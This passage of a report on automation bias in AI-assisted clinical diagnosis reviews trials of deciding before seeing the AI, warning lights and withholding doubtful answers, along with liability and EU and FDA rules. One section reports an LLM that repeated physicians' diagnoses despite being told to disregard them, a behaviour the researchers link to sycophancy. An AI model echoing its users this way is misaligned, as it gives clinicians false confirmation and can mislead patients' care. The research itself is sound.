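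Before-and-after studies can't detect never-skilling, because a trainee who never had the skill shows no decline. Researchers would need to randomly assign new trainees to learn with or without AI and then test both groups unaided. They should also test both groups with a tool that is sometimes wrong, since a trainee who can't make the diagnosis alone may be unable to recognize a wrong answer. Life.hu describes a study of 111 beginning medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, and the students' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

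## What keeps clinicians checking

If the doctor in the invented case had listed his own diagnoses before opening the chatbot, he might have included a blood clot. He would then have had a reason to ask about recent operations and another diagnosis to compare with pneumonia. Listing diagnoses first could therefore help clinicians both gather information and evaluate the tool's answer. Most other remedies address one part of the problem, for example by correcting clinicians' trust in a tool or by hiding answers that are probably wrong. Researchers have tested several of these, but nearly always on written cases with the findings already collected. The results therefore show much more about how clinicians evaluate an answer than about how they gather information.

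### Whether to decide before seeing the AI's answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 US physicians to use a customized GPT-4 in one of two ways. One group pasted in a written case, read the AI's suggested diagnoses and next steps, then gave their own answers. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical references, then gave the AI the case and their answers and decided whether to revise. In both groups, the AI could compare its assessment with the physician's and criticize each diagnosis.

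Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% when they decided before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of deciding first to 7.6 in favor of seeing the AI's answer first), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This trial therefore does not support the rule that clinicians should always decide first.

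The study also doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. The AI alone scored 87% on average, so physicians who moved toward its answers would mostly improve, whether they had examined its reasoning or just deferred. The researchers planted no errors, and an average over all the cases can't show which group was better at catching the AI's mistakes.

The earlier example of 1,000 invented patients shows how these two things can come apart. The tool is right about 900 patients, and clinicians using it are right about 97% of those and 40% of the other 100. Suppose that deciding first would raise the 40% to 60%, but lower the 97% to 93% because some clinicians would cling to their own wrong answers. They would then correctly diagnose 20 more of the patients whom the tool gets wrong and 36 fewer of those it gets right. A trial would favor seeing the tool's answer first, although deciding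 first made clinicians much better at catching errors. The two orders would break even when:

0.20 × (1 − r) = 0.04 × r

r = 0.20 / 0.24 ≈ 0.83

With these figures, clinicians should make their own decision before consulting the tool if it is right less than about 83% of the time. They might also do this with a more accurate tool if its errors are unusually dangerous, such as missed clots.

Clinicians can still follow bad advice after writing down their own answer. In the skin-lesion experiment by Micocci and colleagues, the GPs had just diagnosed every lesion alone, yet many switched to the AI's wrong diagnoses. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians decided before seeing the AI's answer. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8% of cases. All but one of the falls were by a single point out of four.

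The trial also left out gathering information, the step at which the invented doctor went wrong. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that physicians were given the history, examination and test results. The GP trials by Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that the best order for gathering information depends on what the tool shows. A list of possibilities seemed to help more at the start of the consultation than after the GP had made a first diagnosis. A single confident answer at the start could have the opposite effect, but those trials didn't test one.

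### When the doctor's answer sways the AI

When clinicians decide first, their answers can also bias the AI's. The 58 cases mentioned earlier, in which an LLM tended to repeat diagnoses it had already seen, came from this trial. The effect was smaller for next steps. The AI's suggestions included all of the physician's in 52% of cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers. They connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. Training models on human ratings that reward agreement can encourage this tendency.

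Agreement from an AI that has already seen the doctor's answer is weak evidence. Suppose an AI working independently lists the doctor's diagnosis 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 30% of the time when the doctor is wrong. A doctor who is 75% sure has odds of 3 to 1, and the AI's agreement raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%:

3 × (0.90/0.30) = 9

Now suppose that showing the AI the doctor's answer raises those two percentages to 98% and 80%. The odds rise only to about 3.7 to 1, so the doctor should be 79% sure, even though the AI's reply looks just as encouraging.

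The doctor can get around this simply by writing down an answer where the AI can't see it, giving the AI only the findings, and then comparing the two answers. Everett and colleagues didn't test this, and the two opinions wouldn't be fully independent, because the AI would still know only what the doctor had thought to ask.

### Making people think first

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early experiment, conducted online with 199 people, none of them clinicians. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds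 for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions, and the three forcing designs did about equally well. But accuracy across all questions hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing.

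People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A hospital that chose software based on which version clinicians preferred might therefore pick the one that made them worst at catching errors. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the benefit of forcing was clear only for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the people least inclined to check may benefit the least.

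Waiting 30 seconds per patient for an AI tool's output would take 12 minutes from a doctor who sees 24 patients in four hours, which is more than a whole appointment. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes a framework for deciding, among other things, whether a tool should show its output at once, after the doctor's first review, or only on request. The framework suggests that delaying the output may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but it includes no test of this.

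### Asking doctors whether the AI is right

Asking doctors whether they believe the tool is a simpler way to make them think. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024). Each physician read 20 written cases, each with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses, then wrote down up to three diagnoses of their own. Half the lists contained the correct diagnosis. For every case, ten of the physicians also had to judge whether the correct diagnosis was on the list.

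Physicians who made this judgment were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, and with ten physicians in each group the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. But the judgments were poor, with 61.5% correct when random guessing would have given 50%.

Judging whether a list contains the right diagnosis is hard for a physician who doesn't know the diagnosis. Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they judged the list correctly and, inferring from the overall figures, only about 21% when they misjudged it. A physician who recognizes the disease will tend to get both answers right, so this difference doesn't show that well-calibrated trust leads to better diagnoses. Asking physicians to judge the list made them think about the AI's reliability but gave them no new information about it.

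### Warning lights

A tool can supply that information by showing how likely each answer is to be right. Qazi and his colleagues tried this after an earlier trial. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors in that earlier trial did worse with flawed advice even though they had taken a 20-hour AI course.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a colored light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval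 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points.

According to the trial's registration, also titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three LLMs from different companies rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the color of the light. The light is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

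This is the most encouraging result for any remedy tested on doctors with a chatbot, but it may overstate how well the lights would work in practice. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the LLMs behind the light had a good chance of spotting them. Amoei and colleagues argue that LLMs are more likely to share the mistakes another LLM makes by itself, so they could give a wrong answer a high rating. The physicians also received both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure added anything to the effect of the lights.

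A warning light can also be wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80 of the 100 patients the invented tool gets wrong, and for 90 of the 900 it gets right. Clinicians who checked only the 170 red cases would find an error in about half of them, compared with one in ten if they checked all 1,000. But 20 errors would have no red light, and clinicians might check those less carefully than if there were no warning lights.

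### Withholding doubtful answers

Designers can go further and hide the AI's answers when they are probably wrong, a method called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (severe trouble breathing). Patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or any combination, and each condition needs a different treatment. The AI scored each condition separately from 0 to 100.

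Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's scores. For the other half, the researchers replaced wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm that the message was not an opinion about whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was wrong or the method judged that score potentially harmful.

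| Treatment decisions | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have (false positive) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Didn't treat a condition the patient had (false negative) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in undertreatment. The paper's full title says that selective prediction "increases false negatives", which is true compared with clinicians who had no AI. Compared with showing the wrong scores, withholding them barely changed false negatives. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

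The clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that a missing score didn't mean this. Or the remaining scores may have drawn their attention. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia might treat the heart failure and stop there. Either way, the missing score influenced them, much as an unmarked mammogram can reassure a radiologist.

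Practice might reduce this effect. Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their work had a false negative rate 13 points higher with withheld scores than without AI. Among those who had used one, the difference was only 2 points. The study wasn't designed to compare these groups, and the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more likely to be physicians.

The test was easier than real use would be in one important way, because the researchers knew the right answers. They could withhold every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores they withheld were correct. A hospital's software would have to estimate which scores were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more of the right ones than the researchers did.

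### Checking the tool on local patients

Regular audits could give clinicians a better estimate of r, the chance that the tool is right, for their own patients. An audit compares a sample of the tool's answers with what the patients turned out to have.

Sakamoto and colleagues did something like this while choosing cases for their experiment. They looked at 381 patients at a community hospital who had used the AI's questionnaire and been admitted within 30 days. The final diagnosis was on the AI's list for 172 of them (45%, with a margin of error of about five points). They also cite accuracy figures of 53% and 73% for AI-generated diagnoses in other groups of patients. A doctor at this hospital who assumed 73% would trust the list far too much. But all 381 patients had been ill enough to need admission, so the 45% figure wouldn't apply to everyone in the waiting room.

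An audit of randomly chosen patients could miss the most important problem, which is that the tool does much worse on unusual patients. In the earlier example, the tool is correct for 99% of ordinary patients, who make up 95% of the total, and for 80% of the rest. A random sample of 200 would include about ten unusual patients and turn up about four errors, two in each group. The hospital would see a reassuring 98% accuracy and have too few unusual patients to notice the difference. If it deliberately sampled 100 unusual patients, it would find about 20 errors and could estimate their error rate to within about eight percentage points.

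The hospital also needs a source for the correct diagnosis other than a record that the tool helped to write. If the doctor accepts the chatbot's diagnosis of pneumonia, the woman's record says pneumonia, and an audit that compared the diagnosis with the record would count the chatbot as correct. An auditor would discover the clot only by tracing her care to the hospital that found it. This makes audits expensive, and a hospital would have to repeat them when the software or the hospital's patients changed.

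None of the trials described here tested whether clinicians check more carefully after seeing a local audit. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues are a reason for caution, because physicians kept following meaningless AI labels after 60 outcomes had contradicted them. An audit would at least compare the tool's answers with the outcomes for them. It could also measure how often clinicians at that hospital corrected the tool's wrong answers, which is more useful to know than the tool's accuracy.

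### The legal risk of disagreeing

Clinicians also have to consider how a decision would look in court. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, by Bernstein and colleagues and later published in *Nature Health*, describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in a hypothetical case. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. As a result, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

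Some participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-reading group. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

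This gives radiologists a legal reason to form their own opinion first. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers think double reading should also reduce anchoring and automation bias, although it may take longer. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy, and a radiologist who recorded a hasty first impression could still look more careful to a jury.

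The experiment also shows why radiologists might be reluctant to overrule AI. Even after two readings, more than half the participants blamed the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports earlier work by the same team, using the same case, in which people were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for a missed bleed if the AI had missed it too. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He adds that this caution leads to extra scans, discomfort and anxiety for patients.

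A radiologist who doubts an AI's warning can usually order more tests at little legal risk, but takes a large risk by dismissing it. Suppose the radiologist correctly believes that 95 of 100 flagged scans are normal. Dismissing all the warnings would miss abnormalities in five patients, any of whom might sue. Following them all would put 95 patients through unnecessary tests, but few would have grounds for a serious claim. Some of this caution is medically justified, since the five patients need help. But the legal risk can also give the radiologist a reason to follow a warning when the expected medical benefit is too small to justify the tests.

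The experiment provides less evidence about missed diagnoses that follow a false all-clear, which are a larger worry for diagnostic dependence. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether double reading would reduce liability when the AI fails to detect the abnormality. If agreeing with the AI makes a radiologist look less culpable in such cases, the law may do little to encourage a second look. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong might help correct this. Penn State reports that this information made people less likely to blame a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital would need good error rates to offer as evidence, which a local audit could supply.

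### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of AI systems classified as high-risk, mentions automation bias by name. Companies must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of this tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for unexpected results, interpret its output, and disregard or override it.

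These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). Lawmakers considered moving medical devices into a part of the Act with lighter direct obligations, but decided against it. The date is earlier, December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

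Article 14 of the AI Act relies heavily on awareness, but awareness didn't stop flawed advice from misleading the AI-trained doctors in Qazi's first trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. It also argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A company could presumably claim compliance by pointing to a warning in the manual. Requiring users to catch a minimum share of wrong outputs would test oversight more directly, but Article 14 doesn't do this.

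The Act is stricter about some other uses of AI. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 14 does not require this for a medical diagnosis.

### What the FDA looks for

In the US, the main question is whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current guidance on which software qualifies for the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software must meet four criteria to qualify, and the guidance replaced a 2022 version in January 2026. Software that analyzes medical images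 isn't exempt, so the mammography tools described earlier remain medical devices.

The FDA criterion most relevant to dependence is whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The agency warns that automation bias can make clinicians rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency now treats urgency as a reason to doubt that such a review is possible but doesn't define which decisions are time-critical. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to an article in National Law Review. Its concern about urgency is plausible, but the direct evidence from clinicians is limited. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists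 gave up right answers just as often with a ten-second limit as without one.

Under the new guidance, the FDA intends not to enforce its device requirements against some software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance gives examples of that term but doesn't define it. The exception doesn't cover software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event.

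This change matters because a single recommendation may look more like a finished answer than a list does, so the clinician may have less reason to keep searching. But the evidence doesn't clearly show that lists are better. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was first in a ranked list than when it was the only one offered.

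A right to review the basis for a recommendation also helps only if the clinician uses that right and the mistake appears in the basis. In the invented case, the mistake didn't appear there because nobody had told the chatbot about the knee operation.
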